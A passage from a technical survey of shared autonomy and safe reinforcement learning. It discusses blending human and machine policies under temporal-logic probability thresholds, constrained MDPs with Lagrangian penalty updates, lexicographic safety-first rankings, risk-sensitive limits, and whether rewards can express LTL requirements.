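This calculation does not always produce a valid probability. Suppose the human's weight is 0.5, the human takes some action with probability 0.2, and the repaired policy allows it with probability only 0.05. The machine would have to choose that action with probability (0.05 − 0.10) / 0.5 = −0.1. This is impossible because the human's contribution of 0.10 already exceeds the target, and the machine can only add to it. The human's weight can be at most 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25, at which point the machine never chooses the action. In general, the human's weight b(s) must not exceed π_joint(a|s) / π_human(a|s) for any action a that the human takes with nonzero probability in s.

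Neither version of the study states this condition. Cubuktepe and colleagues compute the joint policy first and then derive the machine's policy from the blending rule, using weights that they chose separately. They give the human less weight in states where the human's policy is likely to fail, which helps, but nothing ensures that the weight is low enough. Their theorem still holds for the joint policy, but it is doubtful whether a machine and a person can produce that policy together.

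The earlier paper by Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu included the condition, because it treated the machine's action probabilities as unknowns between 0 and 1. Its example uses the same small MDP, but the target is now a bad state, to be reached with probability at most 0.21. The human again chooses by coin toss. The closest acceptable policy takes a and c with probability 0.29. The problem has a solution only if the human's weight is at most 0.582, which is the unrounded value of 0.29 divided by 0.5.

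In 2019 Cubuktepe and colleagues reprinted this example with "at least 0.21" as the requirement, but the surrounding text wrongly rejects a policy that reaches the target with probability 0.36 and accepts one with probability 0.16. In the journal version, they corrected the example by changing the requirement to "at least 0.30" and reversing the verdicts. They also corrected the definition of the occupancy measure.

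Adding the missing condition, x(s,a) ≥ b(s) · π_human(a|s) · x(s), closes the gap in the last step. For fixed weights, this condition is linear and fits into the same feasibility test. The designer can also lower b(s) afterwards. A weight of 0 always works, because the machine then carries out the repaired policy and ignores the user's command.

How much this matters depends on the size of the repair. If no action probability changes by more than 0.03 and the human's weight is 0.5, only actions that the human takes less than 6% of the time can prevent the machine from making the repair. Large repairs severely limit the human's weight, because a machine with weight 1 − b(s) can't change any action probability by more than 1 − b(s). If a repair changes an action probability by 0.6 in some state, the human's weight there can be at most 0.4.

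### The wheelchair and the drone

Five people steered the simulated wheelchair, and three flew a simulated drone. Cubuktepe and colleagues computed a separate policy for each person, but the detailed wheelchair results cover one participant on an 8-by-8 grid. That person's estimated policy reached the exit safely with probability 0.546, below the required 0.7. The bisection method met the requirement by changing action probabilities by at most 0.03, while the greedy repair needed a change of 0.15.

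Such small changes can achieve so much because they compound over a run. A trip from corner to corner takes about 14 moves, so making each move 1.8% more likely to go well multiplies the overall probability of success by 1.018¹⁴, or about 1.28, which is just enough to raise it from 0.546 to 0.7. In the small MDP, which has only two decisions, a much smaller improvement, from 0.25 to 0.30, took a change of 0.239.

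On larger grids the greedy repair moved further and further from the human's policy, while the bisection method stayed at about 0.05:

| Grid | States | Transitions | Greedy: seconds | Greedy: largest change | Bisection: seconds | Bisection: largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2,304 | 36,864 | 14.12 | 0.145 | 31.49 | 0.031 |
| 10 × 10 | 3,600 | 57,600 | 23.80 | 0.231 | 44.61 | 0.042 |
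| 12 × 12 | 14,400 | 230,400 | 250.78 | 0.339 | 452.27 | 0.050 |
| 20 × 20 | 40,000 | 640,000 | 913.23 | 0.373 | 1,682.05 | 0.048 |

Bisection takes about twice as long as the greedy method if it runs to the end. The journal version adds a fairer comparison, in which bisection stops as soon as it matches the greedy result. It then takes 8.40 seconds on the smallest grid and 336.41 seconds on the largest, well under the greedy method's times.

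These models are still small. Half an hour of computing covers one wheelchair in a room of 400 cells. Extra obstacles enlarge the model more than extra floor space does, because the state has to include each obstacle's position. With a second moving obstacle, the model of the eight-by-eight room grows to 82,944 states and 5.3 million transitions, and the greedy repair in the earlier paper ran out of memory on a machine with 8 gigabytes. But this computation happens before the wheelchair moves, and blending takes almost no time during a trip.

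The drone had to patrol three regions in order while avoiding two enemy aircraft and two forbidden zones. The model has 15,625 states, or 25³, probably because each of the three aircraft has 25 possible positions. The human policy again fell short of the 0.7 threshold. Cubuktepe and colleagues write that it "violates the specification with a probability of 0.496", which could be the probability of success or of failure, but the two differ by less than one percentage point. Bisection repaired the policy in 749 seconds with a largest change of 0.038. The greedy method took 481 seconds, but its largest change was 0.418. At a threshold of 0.9, bisection found a repair in 780 seconds with a largest change of 0.093, while the greedy method had found none after 45 rounds and an hour of running.

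They then limited the expected time to reach the next region. The largest change in any action probability was:

| Limit on expected time | β = 0.7 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.038 | 0.093 |
| 80 | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| 40 | 0.126 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 0.380 | 0.598 |

Tight time limits take far more control from the operator than the stricter safety threshold does. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 without a time limit adds 0.055 to the repair, whereas cutting the expected time from 80 to 20 adds 0.326 at the lower threshold and 0.498 at the higher one. A designer can use these figures to decide whether saving the last few minutes justifies the loss of operator control. By the limit derived above, the repair of 0.598 means the operator's weight can be at most about 0.4 in at least one state.

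The threshold applies to each leg of the patrol, not to the whole patrol. After the drone visits the third region, the formula requires it to reach the first without crashing or entering a forbidden zone. A drone that succeeds on each leg with probability exactly 0.7 completes a circuit of three legs with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. At 0.9 per leg, it completes ten legs with probability of about 0.35. LTL can express the endless patrol as a formula, but the probability of satisfying that formula is 0 if every leg carries some fixed risk of failure.

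### How far the guarantee reaches

All the success probabilities in these experiments come from the model. Cubuktepe and colleagues rely on their theorem and the model checker PRISM when they report that a repaired policy satisfies the requirement. The journal version explains that the system blends the commands at run time but reports no trips in which a person used the result.

The earlier paper briefly describes one such test. On the eight-by-eight grid, the human policy succeeded with probability 0.546, the machine's policy with 0.906 and the blended policy with 0.747. The same participant then steered with the machine's help, and Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu observed that the machine mostly corrected intentionally bad decisions. They don't report the number of trips or crashes in this test. Their figure of roughly 70% without a crash comes from simulating the blended policy.

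Other researchers have tested assistance on people, with less emphasis on proof. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), 16 people flew a simulated drone with a trained assistant and with a placebo that did nothing. Seven succeeded significantly more often with the assistant, and 11 crashed significantly less often. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) blends commands on a real legged robot. The machine's commands had a weight of 0.3, which dropped to 0.1 whenever the operator touched the joystick. Operators used the joystick 42% of the time, compared with 88% when they steered alone, and the robot stayed at least 0.25 metres from the centre of any obstacle, compared with 0.16 metres. Blended help can therefore work for real people, but nobody has measured whether the wheelchair's calculated 0.7 holds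 with a person at the controls.

With β at 0.7, up to 30% of trips may end in a crash or never end. The method chooses the acceptable policy closest to the human's. If that policy's success probability were above 0.7, a policy slightly closer to the human's would also be acceptable, so the best solution lies exactly at the threshold. A policy with a success probability of 0.906 was available on the same grid. The method gives up the difference to leave the user's habits almost untouched, and the user may not know this. A real wheelchair would need a far higher β, and the largest changes to the user's policy would grow with it.

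The experiments don't show that temporal logic was necessary. Both tasks amount to reaching a target before something bad happens, and a reward of 1 for safe arrival expresses that just as well. The journal version drops most of the logic, on the grounds that LTL requirements reduce to reaching a set of states. The threshold and the preference for the user's own behaviour are the real additions to plain maximisation. Cubuktepe and colleagues say that rewards fail for more complicated formulas, but that is a separate mathematical question.

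The guarantee also depends on how well the researchers know the user. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate that 1,060 demonstrations keep the estimated success probability of the human's policy within 0.05 of the true value, with 99% confidence. The number fits Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, since 1,060 is the smallest n with

2 · exp(−2 · n · 0.05²) ≤ 0.01.

The earlier paper allowed an error of 0.1 and needed an n of only 265. Cubuktepe and colleagues call n both the number of commands and the number of demonstrations, so it is unclear which it counts. If it counts commands, about 75 trips across the small room are enough, but the inequality assumes independent samples, and successive commands on one trip are not independent. If it counts demonstrations, each a full trip, few users would have the patience to provide enough. Cubuktepe and colleagues do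 not report how many commands their participants gave.

Even a perfect estimate of how often the user succeeds alone would not show how well the blend works, because users with the same success rate can need different help. Two people may both succeed 55% of the time, but one fails by cutting corners too close to the vacuum cleaner and the other by getting stuck behind furniture.

In the 2019 version, Cubuktepe and colleagues examine how much the result depends on the particular user. They took the drone operator's policy, changed its action probabilities by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5, and computed the repair again:

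| β | Change to the human's policy | Resulting change in the repaired policy | Repair needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.170 | 0.032 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.036 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.270 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.345 | 0.092 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.101 |

The last column barely changes within each threshold, so the size of the repair depends mainly on β. This helps anyone who has to fit the system to many users. But the repaired policy changes by at least as much as the human's policy does, so each user needs a new one.

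The table, which the journal version omits, does not cover the more worrying case, in which the user changes and the machine's policy stays the same. In the small MDP, with a threshold of 0.30 and a weight of 0.5, the machine chooses a and c with probability 0.98. If the user's own probability of choosing them then drops from 0.5 to 0.3, the joint success probability falls from 0.30 to 0.28, and the requirement no longer holds. A policy that meets the threshold exactly has no margin for such a change.

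Cubuktepe and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the user's commands are consistent and always aimed at the task, which rules out a user who adapts to the assistance. They also note that a new task requires learning the user's policy again, and suggest transferring what the system has learned from one task to another.

### Safety whatever the user does

Some researchers avoid the dependence on a human model by limiting the user's influence where it could do harm. Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, divide the formula into hard requirements, such as avoiding obstacles, and soft ones, such as visiting all the bases. The robot's velocity is

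u = u_machine + κ · u_human,

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the robot's position. It falls to 0 as the robot approaches any state from which the hard requirements can no longer be met. The hard requirements therefore hold for every possible human input, including a malicious one, and the user can still influence how far the robot satisfies the soft ones.

Ahlberg and Dimarogonas, in *Mixed-Initiative Control Synthesis*, use the same rule for a robot whose user has a task of their own that the robot has to guess. With d for the distance to the nearest such state, d_s for a safety distance and ε for the width of a transition zone, they set

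κ = ρ(d − d_s) / (ρ(d − d_s) + ρ(d_s + ε − d)),

where ρ(z) is e^(−1/z) for positive z and 0 otherwise. If d_s and ε are both half a metre, the user's command counts in full from one metre away, counts half at 75 centimetres and not at all within 50. The decline is steep: at 60 centimetres κ is already below 0.001. Both κ and the wheelchair's b(s) reduce the user's influence in dangerous places, but b(s) relies on an estimate of how the user behaves there, and κ does not.

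This kind of guarantee is possible only if the robot can be certain of avoiding the hazards. Guo and colleagues analyse a robot that moves exactly as its controller directs. But the wheelchair may drift into a neighbouring cell on any move, and the vacuum cleaner moves at random, so once the two are close, there may be no command that rules out a crash. In such a model, a threshold below 1 may be the best possible guarantee.

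A guarantee that must hold whatever the operator does may also have to be weaker. Hajnorouzi and colleagues require their driver-support system to keep a car behind the one in front until it reaches its destination, but their formula uses a weaker form of "until" that also holds if the car never gets there. The wheelchair's formula holds only if the wheelchair arrives. A controller could hardly guarantee arrival when a driver may simply stop.

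Blending also needs constant input from the user. Guo and colleagues raise this objection to frameworks such as minimal blending, whereas theirs lets the user step in at will. *Flip-Team* (2026) makes a similar complaint and adds that blending methods rely on accurate guesses about the user's intent and on hand-tuned rules, without guarantees of stability. It proposes that the machine run on its own while the human can override it. The criticism about guarantees is less fair to the wheelchair study, which proves something about its blended policy, but the criticism about constant input applies fully, because the machine has nothing to blend when the user lets go of the joystick. Roboticists have not settled on either arrangement. *SAPS* compares takeover with an equal blend and with a blend weighted by how closely the two commands agree in direction.

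A newer technique could guarantee a probability threshold while leaving the user some freedom. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) starts from a temporal logic formula, a required probability of satisfying it, and a cost function. Before the system runs, an algorithm computes a set of permitted inputs for each state. Any policy that stays within these sets meets the threshold. While the system runs, a second algorithm chooses the permitted input with the lowest cost. A person could choose the input instead. The machine would then block only commands outside the set, and the guarantee would hold for any user, even if their policy is unknown.

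## The case for maximising reward under a limit or a ranking

The wheelchair study looks for the policy closest to the user's own among those that arrive safely often enough. A constrained MDP divides the problem in the same way, but with expected reward in place of closeness to the user. Besides the reward it has one or more costs, each with a limit d, and the problem is to

maximise, over policies π, the expected reward R(π), subject to an expected cost C(π) of at most d.

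If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, the expected cost is the probability of a crash. Limiting the expected cost then sets a threshold on that probability, so this view overlaps with the temporal logic one.

People who favour constrained MDPs think that performance and safety should be specified differently. A faster trip is always better, whereas a safety requirement such as "a crash on at most one trip in twenty" is a standard that a policy either meets or fails. The designer can set this standard without deciding how many seconds of travel time a crash is worth.

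Expressing every requirement as a penalty in one reward also gets harder as requirements are added. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tried seven sizes of penalty for each requirement and trained a policy for every combination. With the marker alone, many of the seven penalties worked. With the marker and the lava, 2 of 49 combinations gave a policy that met both requirements and did well on the main task. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did. A finer search might have found one that worked, but each new requirement multiplies the number of training runs by seven. Roy and colleagues prefer costs that are 1 whenever a behaviour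 occurs and 0 otherwise, because the limit is then a share of time, which is easy to understand.

### Why a fixed penalty fails

Suppose the wheelchair has two routes. The fast one passes close to the vacuum cleaner, earns 10 on average and ends in a crash with probability 0.2. The slow one goes round the furniture, earns 4 and never crashes. The limit on the crash probability is 0.05. A wheelchair that takes the fast route with probability p earns 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p on average and crashes with probability 0.2p. The limit therefore caps p at 0.25, so the best policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and earns 5.5 on average.

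Now drop the limit and subtract a penalty for each crash instead:

| Penalty per crash | Always fast | Always slow | Fast a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 |

Any penalty below 30 makes "always fast" the best policy, and any penalty above 30 makes "always slow" the best. At exactly 30, every mixture of the two scores 4, including "always fast", which crashes four times as often as the limit allows. No fixed penalty therefore singles out the best policy under the limit. The break-even penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling all the rewards raises it to 60 but doesn't change the best policy under the limit.

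Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, builds on Eitan Altman's classic book on constrained MDPs and concludes that, in general, no single reward on the same states and actions can replace the limit. This is because a constrained MDP may have no optimal policy that never randomises, while an ordinary MDP always has one. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right penalty would be enough "the scalarization fallacy". Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) repeat the warning in *ReLOAD* and test it on five simulated robot tasks. They trained some agents with a fixed penalty, set to the average that earlier runs had ended with. These agents all did worse than agents whose penalty kept adjusting by the method that the paper proposes.

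The reward lost by using a fixed penalty depends on which other policies are available. Suppose there is also a medium route that earns 6 and crashes with probability 0.04. Any penalty between 25 and 50 then makes it the single best choice, and it stays within the limit. Taking the fast route one time in sixteen, and the medium route otherwise, would raise the expected reward to 6.25, so the fixed penalty loses only 0.25, compared with 1.5 before. A large room offers many policies in between, so the loss there may be small. Moskovitz and colleagues add that a fixed penalty comes close to the best result when the limit is extreme, so that either the cost or the reward dominates. But Szepesvári shows with a two-state example that ruling out randomisation can lose as much as the whole difference between the best policy and the worst.

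An optimal policy needs little randomness. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a policy that never randomises. With one limit, the wheelchair needs to choose randomly between two moves in at most one state.

Even one coin toss may be hard to defend to a user who gets hurt, and Szepesvári mentions autonomous driving as a field where randomising raises questions of accountability. But forbidding randomisation makes a constrained MDP harder to solve. When randomisation is allowed, the problem is a linear programme in the occupancy measures, which standard software solves efficiently. Otherwise, even deciding whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. For example, suppose a robot in a building with N rooms earns 1 each time it leaves its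 base. An upper and a lower limit can force its discounted reward to equal 1 + γ^N + γ^(2N) + …, so that it has to return to base exactly every N steps. If it never randomises, it can do this only by touring all the rooms and visiting each one once. Finding such a tour is a well-known NP-hard problem.

The best policy can also depend on where trips start. Suppose half of all trips begin in an empty room, where nothing can go wrong. The overall crash probability is then 0.5 × 0.2p. Under the limit of 0.05, the wheelchair can take the fast route in the busy room half of the time instead of a quarter. A user in the busy room then faces a crash probability of 0.1, twice the limit, because other trips are safe. An ordinary MDP has a policy that is best from every starting state, so this dependence does not arise. Under a crash limit, a designer can prevent it by setting a separate limit for each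 starting state.

### The axioms that a limit breaks

Someone who wants the crash probability to stay within 0.05 prefers any policy within that limit to any policy outside it. Among policies within the limit, they prefer more reward to less. Bowling and colleagues point out that such preferences can violate two of their axioms, independence and continuity. The two routes are enough to show both violations.

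The slow route is better than the fast one because the fast one breaks the limit. This preference reverses when each route is given a weight of one quarter and mixed with the slow route at three quarters. The slow route is unchanged by the mixing and earns 4. The mixture of fast and slow earns 5.5 and crashes with probability 0.05, which is within the limit, so it is now the better option, and this reversal violates the independence axiom.

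For continuity, take the best mixture, the slow route and the fast route, in that order of preference. Some blend of the best mixture and the fast route should be exactly as good as the slow route. But adding any amount of the fast route to the best mixture pushes the crash probability above 0.05, which makes the blend worse than slow. Adding none leaves the best mixture, which is better than slow. There is no break-even point. (The continuity example that Bowling and colleagues print cannot be right as it stands, since it puts outside the limit a history that their independence example needs to be within it.)

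Whether the violation of independence matters depends on what the limit is for. Suppose the coin has come up "fast", so the wheelchair is about to make a trip with a crash probability of 0.2. A designer who could step in at that moment would want to cancel the trip. This makes the plan look incoherent for a single trip, but not for a manufacturer or regulator who counts crashes over thousands of trips, because the limit was always on the crash rate. Hamidi and Deacon similarly describe a foraging animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget, and whose best policy may be to forage only some of the time.

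An advocate of rewards can instead let the reward change during learning. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* shows that no fixed reward can express a class of goals that includes constrained MDPs, and recasts these goals as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. Most practical methods for constrained MDPs use games of this kind.

### Adjusting the penalty during learning

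Lagrangian methods, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, treat the penalty λ as one more unknown. They combine the reward and the limit in one expression,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d),

and repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a number of trips and estimate its expected cost C.
2. Replace λ with λ + η · (C − d), or with 0 if the result is negative, where η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.
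3. Improve the policy with any ordinary learning algorithm, using reward minus λ times cost as the reward.

In the example, L is 4 + 6p − λ · (0.2p − 0.05). Its highest value over all p is 7 when λ is 20, 5.5 when λ is 30 and 6 when λ is 40. The best permitted policy has a reward of 5.5, and the last term never lowers the score of a policy that respects the limit, so none of these maximums can be below 5.5. The difference between the lowest maximum and the best permitted reward is called the duality gap, and here it is zero. The same holds for every finite constrained MDP with a policy that meets the limits, because the problem is a linear programme. A search over λ can therefore find the right penalty and the right expected reward.

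The learner may still not find the right policy. While λ is below 30, the learner moves to "always fast" and exceeds the limit by 0.15, so λ rises by 0.15η per round. Once λ is above 30, the learner moves to "always slow" and stays 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05η per round. λ therefore hovers around 30, with about three slow rounds for every fast one. Averaged over training, the wheelchair takes the fast route a quarter of the time, which is the right proportion. But at any given moment the policy is either "always fast" or "always slow", and an engineer who stops training at a random moment has a one-in-four chance of keeping "always fast", which crashes on one trip in five.

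Moskovitz and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked smooth when averaged over several training runs, but within a single run the walker switched between walking normally and lying on the ground. Storing all the policies from training and drawing one at random for each trip would reproduce the correct average. Averaging the parameters of the neural networks doesn't work, because the resulting network doesn't behave like an average of the originals.

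Adjusting the penalty still tends to do better than guessing it. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained six simulated robots to move while keeping the average torque on their motors below 25%. The results for three of them were:

| Penalty | Swimmer: torque | Swimmer: reward | Half-cheetah: torque | Half-cheetah: reward | Walker: torque | Walker: reward |
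|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.4% | 94.4 | 37.8% | 2,989.5 | 24.6% | 3,364.1 |
| 0.00001 | 37.4% | 65.1 | 40.8% | 2,462.3 | 28.4% | 3,198.9 |
| 0.1 | 32.8% | 16.5 | 13.9% | −0.4 | 13.6% | 823.5 |
| 100 | 2.4% | 11.7 | 13.9% | −2.4 | 17.8% | 266.1 |
| adjusted | 24.0% | 72.7 | 26.7% | 1,547.1 | 25.2% | 591.6 |

A fixed penalty of 0.1 was too weak for the swimmer and so strong for the half-cheetah that the robot earned no reward. The adjusted penalty worked well for the swimmer, but three of the six robots ended slightly above the limit with it. Tessler and colleagues describe such results as "near feasible". The adjusted penalty failed badly with the walker, since the policy with no penalty already met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward.

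In another of their tasks, which resembles the wheelchair's, a rover crosses a grid with rocks, and shorter paths have more rocks along them. The researchers limited the probability of hitting a rock to 0.5 in one version and 0.01 in the other, and the rover learned a safer path under the stricter limit.

Tessler and colleagues prove that their method converges to a policy within the limit, under assumptions that include one about the shape of the cost. The theorem does not guarantee the best such policy, and "always slow" would satisfy it. Their method, like nearly all published methods that update the policy and the penalty at different speeds, changes the policy quickly and the penalty slowly. Szepesvári argues that this "just cannot work" when the best policy has to randomise, because only the slower of the two converges. In a simulation with a single state and two actions, the policy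 did converge when it changed slowly and the penalty quickly, but it took a long time and oscillated on the way. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that swapping the speeds works.

Moskovitz and colleagues propose another remedy. Each update uses twice the current measurement minus the previous one, to extrapolate the trend. Suppose the wheelchair's crash rate was 0.20 in the last round and is 0.10 in this one. The usual rule compares 0.10 with the limit of 0.05 and raises the penalty. The new rule compares 2 × 0.10 − 0.20 = 0 with the limit and lowers the penalty. The policy updates need the same correction, because correcting only the penalty or only the policy can leave the cycle in place. For a finite MDP with an exact table of values, they prove that the last policy converges to the best one within the limit. They have no such proof for neural networks, but the swings became much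 smaller there too. The walker learned to move forward on its knees, which satisfied both demands.

### Safety first, reward second

A designer who does not want to accept any fixed rate of crashes can instead rank safety above reward, and use reward only to choose between equally safe policies. This kind of ranking is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

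Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, work out which preferences lead to a ranking. They add an axiom called Safety First, which says that any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a prospect worse than every safe one. This contradicts continuity, so they require continuity only among safe outcomes. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence, and add that past events do not affect preferences about the future. From these assumptions they prove that each run has a pair of scores. The first, u₁, is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second, u₂, collects reward. If a harmless event e comes before a continuation τ, then u₁ stays the same and

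u₂(e·τ) = (1 + u₁(τ)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(τ).

The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so reward collected before a crash is not counted. A policy with a higher u₁ always ranks higher, and u₂ breaks ties.

Rankings violate the continuity axiom but satisfy independence, which constrained MDPs violate. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the good behaviour of optimal policies under a ranking to this difference. In any finite model with discounting, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. In the example, that policy always takes the slow route.

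Any crash penalty above 30 also selects the slow route. In a given finite MDP, a large enough penalty always reproduces the ranking, as the earlier calculation showed. A limit, however, may have no equivalent penalty. The penalty needed to reproduce the ranking also differs between models, and no single finite penalty would work in every environment. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

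The drawback is that the ranking puts avoiding one crash in 10,000 trips above any amount of reward. Exact ties in safety are also rare in a room where the wheelchair sometimes drifts and the vacuum cleaner moves at random, so the second score would hardly ever matter. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that rankings suit only goals that nobody is willing to trade off, which may be uncommon. In earlier work that they cite, Wray and colleagues let each goal fall short of its best value by an agreed amount before the next goal counts. This makes rankings more useful, but the agreed amount is itself a limit.

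A ranking that puts "no crash" first can leave the wheelchair parked, as a very large crash penalty can. Putting safe arrival first avoids this, and speed and the user's wishes can then come second.

### What an average can hide

The main objection to constrained MDPs is that an average can look acceptable while a few runs go terribly wrong. Suppose a scratch has a cost of 1 and a serious injury a cost of 100, with a limit of 0.05 on the expected cost per trip. A wheelchair that scratches someone on one trip in 20 just meets this limit, and so does one that seriously injures someone on one trip in 2,000. Under the constraint, the two are equally safe, so the second scores higher if it is a little faster.

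Several alternatives pay attention to the distribution of costs as well as the average:

- A probability limit allows an event only with a stated probability. A designer could limit injuries to one in 100,000 trips and scratches to one in 20. This is the threshold requirement from temporal logic, and it requires the designer to name each kind of harm in advance.
- A quantile limit restricts the cost that a given share of trips stays within. At 99%, it would favour the wrong wheelchair, because 99% of the second one's trips cost nothing at all.
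- Conditional value at risk is the average cost of the worst trips, say the worst 1%. For the first wheelchair these are all scratches, with an average of 1. For the second, one in 20 of them is an injury, and the average is 5. A limit of 1 therefore allows the first and excludes the second.
- A utility constraint limits the average of some function of the cost, such as the amount by which a trip exceeds a budget. With a budget of 1, the first wheelchair has no excess and the second has an average excess of 99/2,000, or about 0.05.

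These alternatives matter when harm varies in severity or builds up over a run, but they add little when the only harm is a crash that ends the trip.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed a practical Lagrangian method for utility constraints. They add a running total of the run's cost to the state, since a driver who has used almost the whole budget should be more careful than one who has used none. The learning algorithm estimates the whole distribution of future costs, whereas standard methods estimate only the average. Each training run starts with a randomly chosen budget, so the operator can set the budget afterwards without retraining.

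They compared this with a limit on average cost for a simulated car that drives to a series of goals. The budget was 25 per run:

| Limit on | Budget in training | Reward | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| average cost | random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| average cost | fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| excess over budget | random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
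| excess over budget | fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The first car's average cost of 24.4 satisfies the constrained MDP, but more than a third of its runs exceed the budget, usually by a wide margin. Limiting the excess reduces this share to 9.4% and lowers the reward by only 2%. Training with a fixed budget leaves almost no runs over budget but lowers the reward by 18%.

Taken literally, the new constraint allows no excess in any run, and 9.4% is far from zero. Moghimi and Ávila Pires allow a small tolerance, because a limit of exactly zero may be impossible to meet and would keep the penalty from ever falling. Their estimates of the cost distribution are also imperfect, and they give no theoretical guarantee of how closely the trained policy keeps to its budget.

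## Can a reward function express a temporal logic requirement?

A reward function can express the wheelchair's requirement, since an undiscounted reward of 1 for safe arrival is enough. This works because the run ends. A robot that must keep returning to the kitchen never finishes, so there is no step at which a designer could reward it for having succeeded. Requirements like this one are the real test of the claim, cited by Cubuktepe and colleagues, that rewards cannot capture temporal logic in general.

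Most of the research is about whether a designer can turn a formula into a reward such that every policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The answer depends on how the rewards along a run combine into a score, whether the reward can depend on earlier steps in the run, and whether the designer knows the transition probabilities. These probabilities are often unknown, because much of this work is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

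### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

The usual automaton for endless tasks is the deterministic Rabin automaton. Its test for success is a list of pairs (G, B) of sets of memory states. A run passes if, for at least one pair, it visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. The task "keep coming back to the kitchen" needs only one pair, in which G contains the memory state that the automaton enters whenever the robot is in the kitchen, and B is empty.

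In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) based a reward directly on this test. In the product MDP, the reward is positive for states in G, negative for states in B, and 0 for all others. If the automaton has several pairs, each pair gives its own reward, and the learner looks for the best policy under each. With a discount factor close to 1, a policy gains by returning to G repeatedly, and a large penalty should stop it from returning to B.

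Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every optimal policy also does so when the discount factor is large enough and the penalty is heavy enough. The designer can then find the successful policy by analysing the Markov chain that each candidate policy produces.

The theorem is false. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, refuted it with two grid worlds of four cells each. (This is the work that Cubuktepe and colleagues cite, in its 2019 conference version.)

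In the first grid, the robot starts in a cell next to two good cells, A and B, and the fourth cell is forbidden. In every cell the robot can rest, which keeps it where it is, or go. From the start, going leads to A or B, each with probability 0.5. From A or B, going leads back to the start or into the forbidden cell, again with probability 0.5 each. The robot has to settle for good in one of the good cells and never enter the forbidden one:

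(FG A ∨ FG B) ∧ G ¬forbidden,

where ∨ means "or" and FG A means that from some moment on the robot is always in A.

The task is easy. The robot goes once and then rests wherever it lands, which satisfies the formula with certainty. But the Rabin automaton has one pair for settling in A and another for settling in B, so each reward favours only one of the cells. Under the reward for A, a robot that lands in B does better by leaving than by resting there. If x is its probability of ending up in A, then

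x = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × x,

because half of the time it reaches A at once, and otherwise it must first get from B back to the start, which works half of the time. The solution is x = 2/3. In the remaining third of runs the robot ends up in the forbidden cell. The reward for B gives the same result by symmetry, and a heavier penalty doesn't help. The final check would correctly find that neither policy always succeeds, and a designer who trusted the theorem would conclude that no policy does.

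Adding the two rewards together does not work in general. If the robot could step directly from A to B, alternating between them forever would earn as much reward as resting but would violate the formula.

The second grid has a single pair with an empty B, so no penalties apply. The robot must keep returning to green cells and never enter a blue one. One action leads to a loop that always satisfies this requirement but earns the reward only on every second step. With probability p, another action leads to earning the reward on every step, and otherwise it leads to a violation. The expected long-run average rewards are therefore 0.5 and p. If p is 0.6, maximising the average reward selects a policy that violates the requirement in four runs out of ten, although another policy always satisfies it. This happens because the average depends on how frequently the robot returns to green cells, while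 the formula only requires it to return infinitely often.

### A translation with an unknown parameter

Hahn and colleagues removed this dependence on frequency by modifying the MDP. They used another type of automaton, a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, in which a run succeeds if it takes certain "accepting" transitions infinitely often. A run may require one guess about how it will continue, which the policy makes as an extra action.

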